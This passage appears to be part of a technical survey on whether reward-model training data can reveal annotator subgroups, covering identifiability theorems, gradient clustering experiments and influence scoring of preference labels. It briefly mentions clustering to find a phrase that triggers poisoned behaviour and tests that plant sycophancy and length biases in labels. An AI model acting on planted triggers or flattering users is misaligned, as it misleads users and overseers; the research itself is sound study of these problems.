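Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics under which one choice per person among three or more answers identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem still assumes a linear score and an unlimited number of people, and it extends the Bradley-Terry model to several answers. It also requires that the features vary freely in every direction around zero, that extreme weights are rare enough, and that people's weights are independent of the prompts and answers they see. A deep reward model learns its features during training, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

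In one experiment, simulated people with one of three personalities each made a single choice between short self-descriptions. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The method alternated between estimating each person's group and training a model for each group. With binary choices, the best models for the two opposed personalities predicted those personalities' preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy. With three-way choices, both reached 58%, which still left most of the gap to models trained with the true group labels, at 76% and 77%.

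Chidambaram and colleagues also consider the case where each person makes many binary choices. These choices can identify a person's weights, but only if there are at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as features, which is impractical for a large reward model.

Anonymous binary choices can sometimes identify subgroups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for exactly two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. The choices identify both groups in almost every case if the data cover all pairs among at least five items. Five items give ten choice rates, enough to solve for nine unknowns (four relative scores for each group and one number for the groups' shares). Four items would give only six rates for seven unknowns.

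*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions beyond swapping the groups' names, from generic identifiability, which allows a set of exceptions with zero volume. Zhang and colleagues prove the generic kind, which is what "almost every case" means here. Exactly opposite groups are among the exceptions. Nearly opposite groups produce almost the same data as the coin-flipping population, so separating them would take a great many labels. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the exact choice rate for each of the ten pairs among five answers to the same prompt. A typical preference dataset rarely covers all ten pairs, and has only one or a few labels for each pair it does cover.

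### What one model learns from a mixed population

A developer who can't identify the groups can't rely on standard training to learn everyone's average preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, momentary errors and differences in labelling instructions. It proves that, with unlimited data covering all pairs equally, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

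The Borda count can differ from the average score when a minority has strong preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the cautious answer 70% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 1% of the time. The cautious answer gets 56% of the labels, so the reward model ranks it first. But its score advantage is +0.85 for the larger group and −4.60 for the smaller one, which averages to −0.24. If every annotator chose the cautious answer 56% of the time, the average would be +0.25.

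In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that no method can reliably rank answers by average score using only anonymous comparisons. The result requires at least two answers, at least two types of people and choice probabilities that vary continuously with scores. One of their proofs adds people who are indifferent between all the answers and scales up everyone else's scores to keep the averages the same. As the indifferent share grows, the labels approach coin flips, whichever answer has the higher average.

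Two labels from the same person, even on different prompts, allow a partial remedy. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model to predict both choices jointly, then apply it to two copies of the same comparison to estimate how much scores vary between people. They use this estimate to approximately correct Direct Preference Optimization. They also found an exact method, but it needs a label from every type of person on every comparison. With more than three types, any exact method of this kind must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

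Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context in anonymous data by training a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. They then measured the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, one version of the method gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The low combined value correctly indicated that the annotators had followed different instructions. But random errors also lower this measure, so a low value is a reason to investigate but isn't evidence of subgroups.

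### Clues in prompts and writing style

These theorems don't account for the information a comparison contains besides the choice. Annotators who write their own prompts reveal their interests, vocabulary and spelling, which may be related to their values. The theorem on three-way choices assumes there is no such relationship, and the result of Saravanan and colleagues treats each question separately. Shirali and colleagues accept that further assumptions might make it possible to identify types from anonymous data.

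Suppose a fifth of the painkiller questions are in clinical shorthand, and members of the minority wrote and judged 80% of these. The cautious answer would get 26% of the labels on shorthand prompts and 81% on the rest, which still averages 70%. A clustering method could find this difference, and the shorthand cluster would contain 64% of the minority's comparisons.

But the same data would appear if all the annotators had the same values and thought that someone who writes in clinical shorthand needs fewer warnings. The cluster consists of prompts written in a certain style, whether or not a subgroup of annotators caused it. Even if the subgroup is real, a fifth of the cluster's comparisons come from the majority, and 36% of the minority's comparisons fall outside it. As with the tax annotators, further training may also make the cluster disappear.

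Clustering on a clue like shorthand writing works well when the clue almost determines who belongs to the group. It can also be useful when the clue is itself the target, such as a phrase that triggers poisoned behaviour. Having everyone label the same comparisons would show whether people who write in shorthand also prefer direct answers to ordinary questions, but only if each person's labels are linked.

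### What each data design permits

The designs below differ in what they can establish with enough data, provided that the assumptions above hold.

| Data from each person | What the developer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous binary choice | The average preference on each question | Whether disagreement comes from subgroups, noise or a lack of preference |
| One anonymous binary choice, with all pairs among five or more answers covered | Two Bradley-Terry groups, in almost every case | Exactly opposite groups; the proof does not cover three or more groups |
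| Linked labels on randomly assigned questions | The groups and their sizes, from 2m − 1 labels per person or sometimes fewer | Which group some individuals belong to, if each has few labels |
| The same question twice | Persistent disagreement | The number and sizes of the groups, and how many people lack a preference |
| One response with an option to abstain | The share of responses without a preference | Persistent disagreement |
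| Repeats and abstentions | Average preference, persistent disagreement and non-binary mass | Whether persistent differences reflect values, habits or sabotage |
| One choice among three or more answers | The distribution of preferences, if scores are linear in known features | Which individuals hold which preferences |

Some projects already collect more information than they keep. For example, each InstructGPT ranking linked several comparisons to one person and included a first choice among at least four answers. If the developer splits a ranking into pairs and stores them without an identifier, the dataset loses the link between them.

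## Experiments that cluster training examples by gradient

A subgroup's gradients may not form a recognisable cluster, even when the data contain enough information to identify the subgroup. To test this directly, researchers could cluster a reward model's gradients and compare the clusters with known groups of annotators, but no published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have clustered the gradients of image classifiers and language models, though, and in some cases they knew the true groups.

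### The common procedure

Most of these experiments use some version of the following steps.

1. The researcher chooses a checkpoint. An untrained model's gradients carry little information about the task, and a model that has memorised its data has gradients near zero. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, first trained a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of their data.
2. The researcher computes a gradient for each example, often only for the LoRA matrices or the last few layers. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, avoided LoRA's initial zero entries by building both matrices from the largest components of the original weights.
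3. Compression shortens the gradients. Random projection, a common choice, multiplies each one by a random matrix to produce a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which approximately preserves inner products.
4. Rescaling stops a few directions or examples from dominating. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, divides each coordinate by the square root of the estimated curvature in that direction, then scales every gradient to length one. Before that last step, the inner product of two rescaled gradients approximates gᵀH⁻¹g′, the same expression as in the influence score apart from its sign.
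5. An algorithm groups the gradients. K-means, for example, places k centres and assigns each gradient to the nearest one. To choose k, researchers often use the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1.
6. If the true groups are known, the researcher compares them with the clusters. The adjusted Rand index checks, for every pair of examples, whether the clusters and the true groups agree on keeping the two together. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

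A high silhouette score means that clusters are compact and well separated, but they may not match any real groups. The painkiller gradients take only two values, so their silhouette score would be a perfect 1 with or without subgroups.

The adjusted Rand index can also be misleading. The painkiller clusters would score about 0.63 against the 75/25 split, although they contain no information beyond the recorded choice. Researchers therefore need to know what score they would get by clustering on the recorded choices alone.

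### Why gradients can expose a minority

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraSP, an early method of this kind. GraSP was meant to find groups on which a classifier performs badly so that training could give them more weight. Earlier methods looked for examples with a high loss, but mislabelled and corrupted examples, which training should ignore, also have a high loss. Zeng and colleagues expected members of a minority group to have similar gradients, and outliers to have isolated ones.

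The explanation uses logistic regression, which predicts a label y (0 or 1) from a list of features x. If p is the predicted probability that y is 1, the gradient is the error p − y multiplied by the features, with one extra entry equal to the error. This closely resembles the gradient of a linear reward model, which is a residual multiplied by a difference in features.

Suppose two photographs have similar features, but the model's error is 0.02 on one and 0.90 on the other. The first gradient is close to zero, while the second is almost as long as the feature vector. If the model fits the majority well, the majority's gradients therefore gather near zero, even if its members look different. The gradients of a poorly fitted minority stay close to its features, which makes the minority easier to distinguish. In each class of Zeng and colleagues' synthetic data, the majority formed four clumps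 and the minority formed one. K-means scored an adjusted Rand index of 0.55 on the features and 0.84 on the gradients.

They also used Waterbirds, a set of 11,788 images that combine photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, and most birds of both kinds appear against their usual background. The groups to recover are the images with usual and unusual backgrounds within each class. K-means scored 0.39 on features from a pretrained image model and 0.72 on the gradients of a logistic regression trained on those features.

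GraSP uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. The table gives GraSP's adjusted Rand index on four datasets, before any deliberate corruption.

| Dataset | Groups within each class | Features | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Majority and minority clumps | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | Land and water backgrounds | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race and sex | 0.30 | 0.55 |
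| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Whether the comment mentions certain identities | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The gap for Waterbirds makes gradients look more helpful than they are, because K-means did much better than DBSCAN on the same features. On CivilComments, the only text dataset, gradients helped little.

All these groups differ in their inputs. The background is part of the photograph, and a duck is a water bird regardless of who labels it. Zeng and colleagues also clustered each class separately, so every example in a clustering had the same label. Annotators with different values instead give different labels to the same input.

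The shrinking effect could still help with preference data, because a minority's choices tend to have large residuals. However, the majority's unusual choices and careless errors tend to have them too. Shrinking can also hide groups, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method obscures subgroups within a well-fitted majority. Similarly, shrinking could hide annotators whose prompts reveal their group, once the reward model learns to predict their choices.

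Zeng and colleagues' results also show why a model's performance is a poor test of whether the clusters used to train it are right. On a corrupted version of Waterbirds, the groups found by a rival method, EIIL, matched the true groups almost no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.01, compared with 0.75 for GraSP. Yet training with EIIL's groups produced 71% accuracy on the worst-performing true group, compared with 68% for GraSP. Much of the later work on language models relies on this kind of indirect test.

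### Clusters in language-model training data

The most accurate recovery of known groups from a language model's gradients comes from Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. They wanted a model to try several approaches to a maths problem instead of repeating one, so they needed training data sorted by approach. They tested their sorting method on solutions from two known sources, the models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed the gradient of each solution's log-probability under a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compressed the gradients by random projection and clustered them. The clusters separated the two models' solutions with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of a cluster that comes from the correct group with the share of that group that the cluster captures.

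The groups in this test are authors, who choose every word of a solution and so influence the gradient through every word, whereas an annotator only chooses between two finished answers. Models also have recognisable writing styles, so clustering the solutions by their text alone might have worked as well. The result is more relevant to annotators who write their own prompts, since their gradients could cluster by writing style, as in the clinical shorthand example.

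Wu and colleagues then clustered a general maths dataset that had no known groups. Training on the clusters improved results by up to 10%, but this does not show what the examples in each cluster had in common. In a separate experiment on arithmetic puzzles, they compared splitting the data by search strategy with splitting it at random. The random split sometimes helped too, but it did not outperform the split by strategy.

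Sridharan and colleagues mixed 12,000 examples from four fields (finance, children's stories, code and mathematics) and assigned each to the cluster whose average gradient was closest in direction to its own. The most distinctive words in one cluster were "said", "happy", "little", "girl" and "mom", and in another they were "stock", "market", "tax" and "investment". Other clusters mixed fields. One combined "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", which suggests that it contained calculations from both code and finance.

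Training a separate LoRA adapter of a seven-billion-parameter model for each gradient cluster gave 59.1% accuracy on the mixed data, compared with 53.3% for clusters of text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) and 38.3% for random clusters. Sridharan and colleagues argue that gradients contain information that text similarity does not. Across 500 pairs of sentences, they found little correlation between embedding similarity and gradient similarity.

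The clusters themselves seem to depend heavily on the text. To avoid computing gradients for every new prompt, the researchers trained a small text classifier to predict the cluster from the prompt alone, and it was 99.4% accurate. Choosing the cluster with the nearest average text embedding was 95.1% accurate. Gradient similarity and text similarity can evidently be unrelated for individual pairs of texts even when the broad clusters are easy to predict from the text. If clusters of comparisons were equally predictable from the prompts, they could contain very little information about the annotators beyond what the prompts already provide.

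Rosser's method lets an example belong to several groups. He fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 instructions with answers, compressed each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800, and looked for 500 directions, or "atoms", so that combining a few of them would approximate each gradient. He then measured each atom's coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.

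Only five atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 457 were below 0.1. The five clearest were short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Rosser concludes that the atoms capture the type of task more than the subject, and notes that they do not recover fine-grained preferences. The training data contained instructions for many kinds of task, so this result may partly reflect the choice of dataset.

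An atom with low coherence can still be meaningful. One atom for bulleted lists had a coherence of only 0.10, but when Rosser shifted the model's weights along it, the share of answers with bullet points rose from 33% to 94%. A shift in the opposite direction reduced the share to zero. A similar test could help to interpret a cluster of comparisons. The developer would shift the reward model's weights in the direction indicated by the cluster's average gradient, then check which annotators' held-out choices the model predicts better.

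### Clusters in preference data

Dutulescu and colleagues clustered gradients from a large preference dataset, but for a different purpose. They modified Direct Preference Optimization, which normally lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, even good ones. Their method reduces the penalty on a token if its gradient resembles that of the chosen answer in the same pair, or the average gradient of all 209,000 chosen answers. In one variant, they replaced the overall average with the averages of two, four or eight clusters.

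The average score across 11 benchmarks was 47.82 with the single average, 46.60 with two clusters, 47.94 with four and 47.89 with eight. The gain from four clusters is 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Its standard error is about 0.18, judging by the variation between the three training runs and assuming the benchmarks are independent. Most of the drop with two clusters comes from a single coding benchmark.

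The gradients that Dutulescu and colleagues clustered also differ from the per-example gradients of a reward model. Each one is computed from the chosen answer alone and shows how to make that answer more probable. Two chosen answers containing similar Python code could therefore have similar gradients even if the annotators chose them for opposite reasons. The researchers did not compare the clusters with groups of annotators.

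Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared clusters of raters with known rater groups, but the raters were simulated and the clusters came from text embeddings rather than gradients. They programmed 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise answers of 20–35 words, detailed answers of 60–90 words, and technical answers of 40–60 words. The raters followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time and produced 971 comparisons. Gopinadh and colleagues represented each rater by the average embedding of the answers that the rater preferred, which has 384 numbers, plus one number for answer length. K-means with three clusters had a silhouette score of 0.199 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.443 against the programmed groups.

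An index of 0.443 is modest for groups that differ so much in length. If each rater chose an answer from their group's preferred length range 80% or 85% of the time, and otherwise chose equally often from the other two ranges, the average answer chosen over 16 comparisons would be about 33 words for the concise group, 50 for the technical group and 70 for the detailed group. The standard errors would be only three or four words, so length alone would place nearly every rater in the correct group. The other 384 numbers probably obscured the difference in length, which fits Gopinadh and colleagues' explanation that the groups differed more in style than in meaning.

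Training a separate reward model for each cluster raised accuracy to 67.9%, from 46.9% for a single pooled model. The improvement is hard to interpret because the pooled model did worse than random guessing.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also groups people directly by their preferences, alternating between assigning users to clusters and refining a reward model for each cluster. It tested this method on 30 users with 50 pieces of feedback each, but measured cluster quality by how well the clusters were separated, with measures such as the silhouette score.

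### Principal components and the missing choice

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for preference directions without computing gradients. They subtracted the internal representation of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They treated each direction as a separate reward.

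For a model with fixed features, these differences are closely related to gradients. Let z again be the features of answer A minus those of answer B, and let s be +1 if the annotator chose A and −1 if they chose B. The chosen-minus-rejected difference is sz, and the gradient is −sz multiplied by the residual.

PCA on the differences largely discards the annotators' choices. Without centring, the principal components depend only on the average of (sz)(sz)ᵀ. Since the choice s is ±1, this equals the average of zzᵀ, so random labels would produce exactly the same components. If the data are centred first, as Luo and colleagues' derivation assumes, the matrix becomes the average of zzᵀ minus mmᵀ, where m is the average of sz. The choices then affect the components, but only through m. Uncentred PCA on gradients keeps a little more information about the choices, because they also affect the size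 of the residual. K-means does distinguish sz from −sz.

The components can still correspond to meaningful differences between answers. Luo and colleagues applied their method to 550,000 comparisons and tested the 100 largest components on separate data labelled by attribute. With features from a two-billion-parameter reward model, the best component for humour predicted 96% of the preferences, compared with 69% for a single trained scoring layer. For user-friendliness, the figures were 80% and 51%. Choosing the best of 100 components inflates these results, but probably not by enough to explain them. With about 80 test comparisons, the best of 100 random guessers would be expected to score around 64%.

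A component for humour shows that some answers in the data are funnier than others, but not that annotators disagree about humour or that any particular annotator likes it. Luo and colleagues need a small set of a new user's own comparisons to weight the components for that user. Anonymous comparisons can thus supply possible directions of disagreement, but placing annotators along them requires comparisons linked to individual annotators.

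*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) separates content from preference by measuring how often a feature of the model's internal activity appears in each of the two answers. The sum of the two frequencies shows whether the feature is present in the pair, and the chosen answer's frequency minus the rejected one's shows whether the feature is more common in the chosen answer. Reversing the choice changes the sign of the difference but leaves the sum the same. If clusters based on the sums match those based on gradients, the gradient clusters probably reflect content.

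### How much content determines similarity

The content of a comparison determines a line through the origin, and the annotator's choice determines only which way the gradient points along it. The choice has less effect on the similarity between two comparisons' gradients when their lines are closer to perpendicular. For example, two comparisons about warnings on medicines might have gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.6 when both annotators choose caution. If one annotator chooses the direct answer instead, the similarity becomes −0.6. For a comparison about medicines and another about poetry, the similarity might change from 0.05 to −0.05, which would be difficult to detect. Individual gradients can cluster by values only if the same value produces similar directions across many subjects.

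Wording also affects a gradient's direction. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) tested LESS, a method that selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a small validation set. They wrote five versions of the same validation examples, changing the wording or layout slightly but not the content, and had LESS select the top 5% of the training data for each. If gradient similarity depended only on content, the five selections would be identical.

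Gu and colleagues measure the overlap between two selections as the number of shared examples divided by the number that appear in either selection. Across five tasks, the average overlap was 48% for Llama-2-7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B, which means that two selections had roughly 65% and 57% of their examples in common. Random selections would share about 5%. Content evidently has a strong effect on gradient similarity, but superficial changes still replaced more than a third of the examples. In the worst case, on a set of school maths problems, two selections shared about 23% of their examples.

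Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by using gradients from a single middle layer, which they chose because its gradients were large but changed little when the wording changed. The overlap rose to 56% and 47%. A developer who clusters comparisons could choose a layer the same way.

These experiments used examples with one answer each. Preference gradients may be less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, because both answers share the prompt and some of its effect cancels when one answer's reward gradient is subtracted from the other's. The effects of the answers' own wording and length do not cancel. Gu and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt by rewording each comparison, keeping the recorded choice, and checking whether the annotator stays in the same cluster.

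### Controls for a difference in values

In these experiments, the interpretable clusters reflected the input, task, format or author. A researcher would have to rule out such explanations before attributing a cluster of annotators to their values.

The most useful control is to have all the annotators label the same set of comparisons. This takes several labels per comparison, and the developer can't reduce the work by choosing only comparisons on which the reward model seems uncertain. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models gave similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed on a comparison, even after training on every annotator's label.

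Shuffling the annotators' identities shows how much clustering would arise by chance, but the result depends on the shuffling method. If the researcher reassigns whole comparisons to random annotators, everyone gets a mixture of subjects, and a cluster like the tax annotators' disappears. The original cluster would then look like a real difference between annotators, although it came from their prompts.

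Shuffling annotator identities within each comparison avoids this mistake. Each annotator keeps the same prompts and each comparison keeps the same vote counts, but the labels under each identity no longer reflect one person's consistent preferences. If each annotator in the painkiller example judged ten such comparisons with the same feature difference, the standard deviation of the annotators' average gradients would be about 0.36 before shuffling and about 0.14 after. In a population where everyone chose the cautious answer 70% of the time, it would be about 0.14 both before and after.

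*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared a model's internal activity on chosen and rejected answers, with a control that shuffled the choices instead of the annotators' identities. The two sets of activity mostly overlapped but had clearly different averages, and the difference disappeared when the choices were shuffled. This confirms that the recorded choices matter, but it doesn't test whether different annotators choose differently.

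An embedding baseline repeats the clustering with embeddings of the prompts and answers instead of gradients, and leaves out the recorded choices. If it matches the known groups just as well, the text explains the result. The researcher can also train a classifier to predict the gradient clusters from the text, as Sridharan and colleagues did, and run a baseline that uses only the choices. When annotators judge a shared set of comparisons, each annotator's list of choices is hard to beat as a baseline, because the gradients contain no other information about that person. Gradients would have to organise the choices better, for example by linking two differently worded comparisons that involve the same value.

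A final check is to form the clusters from one subject and test them on another. If annotators grouped by their choices on medical questions also differ in the expected way on legal questions, the grouping is unlikely to come from the medical prompts or the model's errors on them. A general preference for short answers could still produce the same pattern, so the test comparisons should pair answers of similar length.

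## Experiments that score preference labels by influence

Unlike clustering, which looks for groups without a predefined disagreement, influence scoring requires a standard, usually a validation set of comparisons that the developer trusts. It ranks every training label by how much it conflicts with that standard. Several researchers have tried influence scoring on preference data, mostly with errors they planted themselves.

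### Why the score needs a target

*Concept Influence* (2026) allows the target to be any differentiable function of the model's parameters, not just validation loss. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairness measure (the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups) and the loss on adversarially altered examples as targets. Whatever the target, the score measures a label's gradient along only one direction, so two labels that would change the model in different ways get the same score if they affect the target equally. Labels in a dispute unrelated to the target get scores near zero.

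In the painkiller example, the pooled model gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.70. The scores below are in units of zᵀH⁻¹z, which is positive. A positive score marks a label as harmful.

| Labels in the validation set | Score of a cautious label | Score of a direct label |
|---|---|---|
| All cautious | −0.09 | +0.21 |
| All direct | +0.21 | −0.49 |
| 70% cautious, like the training data | 0 | 0 |

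A developer would flag every direct label using the first validation set and every cautious label using the second. With the third set, the developer would flag nothing, because the trained model already matches the annotators' average. A random sample of the same annotators' work therefore provides no standard for judging labels on the questions that divide them.

### Detecting planted biases

Min and colleagues ran the main test on a reward model. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and planted one of two biases. For length bias, they picked 20% of the comparisons and, among those, switched the label wherever the annotator had chosen the shorter answer, which changed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how much each answer flattered or agreed with the user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers switched the label where the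 annotator had chosen the less sycophantic answer and the two answers' scores differed by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of labels.

They then trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each altered dataset and scored every comparison against a validation set with the opposite tendency. The length validation set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer was shorter, and the sycophancy set contained 171 in which it was less sycophantic.

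A detector flags every label whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more planted labels but also flags more original ones. The ROC curve plots the fraction of planted labels flagged against the fraction of original labels flagged as the threshold changes. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen planted label scores higher than a randomly chosen original one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

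| Method | Basis of the score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Effect on validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Confidence | Model's probability for the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | Model's uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the validation set's average internal activity | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from similar validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

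Ranking by confidence is the same as ranking by the residual, so most of influence's advantage comes from the gradient's direction. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful answer, and flagged the labels that disagreed. At the same false-alarm rate, influence detected 5 percentage points more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o did and 26 points more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 15 and 12 points. Both models are from 2024, so the comparison probably understates what current language models can do.

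The table omits an obvious baseline, which is to flag every label that favours the longer answer. This rule would catch all the planted labels, since they all favour the longer answer. Judging by how many labels the researchers had to switch, about 28% of the remaining labels favour the shorter answer, and the rule would wrongly flag the rest. Its AUC would be about 0.64, which is lower than that of influence but higher than that of any baseline in the table.

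### How many flagged labels are sound

An AUC of 0.80 may sound like a reliable detector, but planted labels are rare, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detections. At the threshold that catches 80% of planted labels, the detector correctly passes 66.4% of the others in the length test and 48.9% in the sycophancy test. With 15,000 comparisons, this gives:

| | Length | Sycophancy |
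|---|---|---|
| Planted labels caught | 787 of 984 | 500 of 626 |
| Original labels flagged | 4,709 of 14,016 | 7,345 of 14,374 |
| Share of flagged labels that were planted | 14% | 6% |

At this threshold, about six out of seven labels flagged in the length test are ones the researchers had not altered. In the sycophancy test it is 15 out of 16, and the detector flags more than half the dataset. Precision is higher at stricter thresholds, and averages 24% for length and 12% for sycophancy across all thresholds, about three times the share of planted labels in the data. A reviewer can use these scores to decide which labels to check first, but they are not accurate enough to justify automatic deletion.

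Influence works much better when the input determines the correct label. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), it found over 90% of switched labels on images of handwritten digits and wrongly flagged under 1% of correct labels. At those rates, if 6.56% of labels were wrong, at least 86% of the flagged labels would be wrong. Influence separated wrong labels from correct ones less clearly on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, which the paper attributes to limited training data, a more complex model and a cruder approximation of the Hessian.

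### A check on the original labels

Some of the unplanted labels that the detector flagged may also have been wrong. To check, Min and colleagues trained a reward model on the unaltered data and selected the 100 comparisons that scored as most harmful. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged these and 100 random comparisons without seeing the original labels.

| Validation set | Comparisons judged | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
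|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers chosen | Top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Short answers chosen | Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less sycophantic answers chosen | Top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less sycophantic answers chosen | Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one of the top-ranked comparisons, a user asks who to call when locked out of a car. The annotator chose a long answer about a jump-start app over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

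The difference between 47 and 13 is too large to be chance, or to come only from a higher error rate wherever annotators chose the longer answer. If they did so in about two thirds of comparisons, and all 13 errors in the random set were among these, the error rate for such comparisons would be only about 20%. But more than a third of the top 100 labels were right, so the survey supports using the scores to prioritise review. A "wrong" label here is one that four other people disagreed with. The public dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so the 47 labels could come from a few people who habitually reward length or from many people who each made an occasional mistake.

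Min and colleagues also tested whether correcting labels improved the model. They switched the highest-scoring labels in the altered datasets, 1.5 times as many as they had planted, and retrained. In the length test, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation comparisons where the shorter answer was correct and fell from 44.9% to 38.1% where the longer one was. Weighted by the number of comparisons of each kind, overall accuracy went from about 47% to 49%, so the model had shifted towards short answers but still did no better than guessing. In the sycophancy test, overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for a model trained on the data before the researchers planted the bias. That test had only 321 comparisons, however, so each of its figures has a standard error of nearly three points.

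### Changing the validation set

When Min and colleagues used a validation set in which annotators had chosen the longer answer, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Inverting the new scores would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the original. The training data and planted labels had not changed, but the new validation set reversed which labels looked harmful, as in the painkiller table.

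The validation comparisons also need to resemble the training data. The researchers built a replacement set of 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has prompts from people's conversations with ChatGPT and answers from a newer model. The more helpful answer was again the shorter one, but the AUC dropped to 0.620, about the same as for the confidence baseline. The small size of the set doesn't explain the drop, because performance with validation examples from the original source levelled off at about 50 examples for length and 100 for sycophancy. A developer could label that many comparisons from the original source in a day.

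Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, scored one preference dataset for its influence on toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They had found that training on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons made models better at recognising unethical acts but more willing to agree with stereotypes, less truthful and more likely to leak private information. To trace these changes, they used pairs of answers that each model gave before and after a stage of training. The scores therefore estimate how far each comparison pushed the model in the direction it moved, whether good or bad.

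Li and colleagues' average scores for their two largest models ranged from −0.018 to 0.124 on a scale from −1 to 1, and varied by target, model and training stage. They also picked out comparisons that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched their intuition. In one, the annotator had preferred an answer that recommended malware for stealing someone's identity. This check started from examples they already suspected, so it doesn't show how many high-scoring comparisons are harmful.

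The rankings for different targets can still overlap considerably. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the rank correlation between influence scores was 0.86 for two evaluation sets of harmful requests. It fell to 0.63–0.72 when one set also included harmless requests.

### Alice and Bob

The nearest published test of annotators with different values is a simulation by Min and colleagues with two labellers, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. It uses HelpSteer2, in which people rated every answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeller applies fixed weights to these four ratings and always chooses the answer with the higher weighted sum. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so correctness counts most and verbosity counts against an answer. The researchers tried five versions of Bob, all with a positive weight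 on verbosity. One version has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. On average, Bob and Alice agreed on 73% of comparisons.

Bob labelled 8,218 training comparisons and Alice labelled 432 for validation. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Score each of Bob's labels by its influence on the loss over Alice's labels.
3. Mark the half with the more harmful scores as mistakes and the other half as correct.
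4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves using the differences in the four ratings, and adopt its weights as Bob's new strategy.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, to nearly 89%. The cosine similarity between their weights rose by 0.45, from an average of about 0.36. When the researchers replaced influence with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours in step 2, Bob's new weights were worse than his old ones. As in the bias tests, about 50 of Alice's labels were enough for a good result.

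The scores therefore contained enough information to work out how Bob's priorities differed from Alice's, even though both labellers' choices depended on several qualities. But the experiment didn't require working out who labelled what, because every training label came from Bob. It also assumed that there were only two labellers, that they would rate each answer identically on all four qualities, that neither ever made a careless choice, and that the developer knew which labeller was right. If Alice and Bob were members of the public with different tastes, the same procedure would teach Bob to imitate Alice.

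A harder version would mix their labels and remove the names. Suppose Bob supplied a quarter of the pool. Since he agrees with Alice 73% of the time, only 27% of his labels, or about 7% of the pool, would conflict with her standard. This is close to the share of planted labels in the length test, so a detector of the same quality would again be wrong roughly six times out of seven. It also could not find the rest of Bob's labels, which match those Alice would have given.

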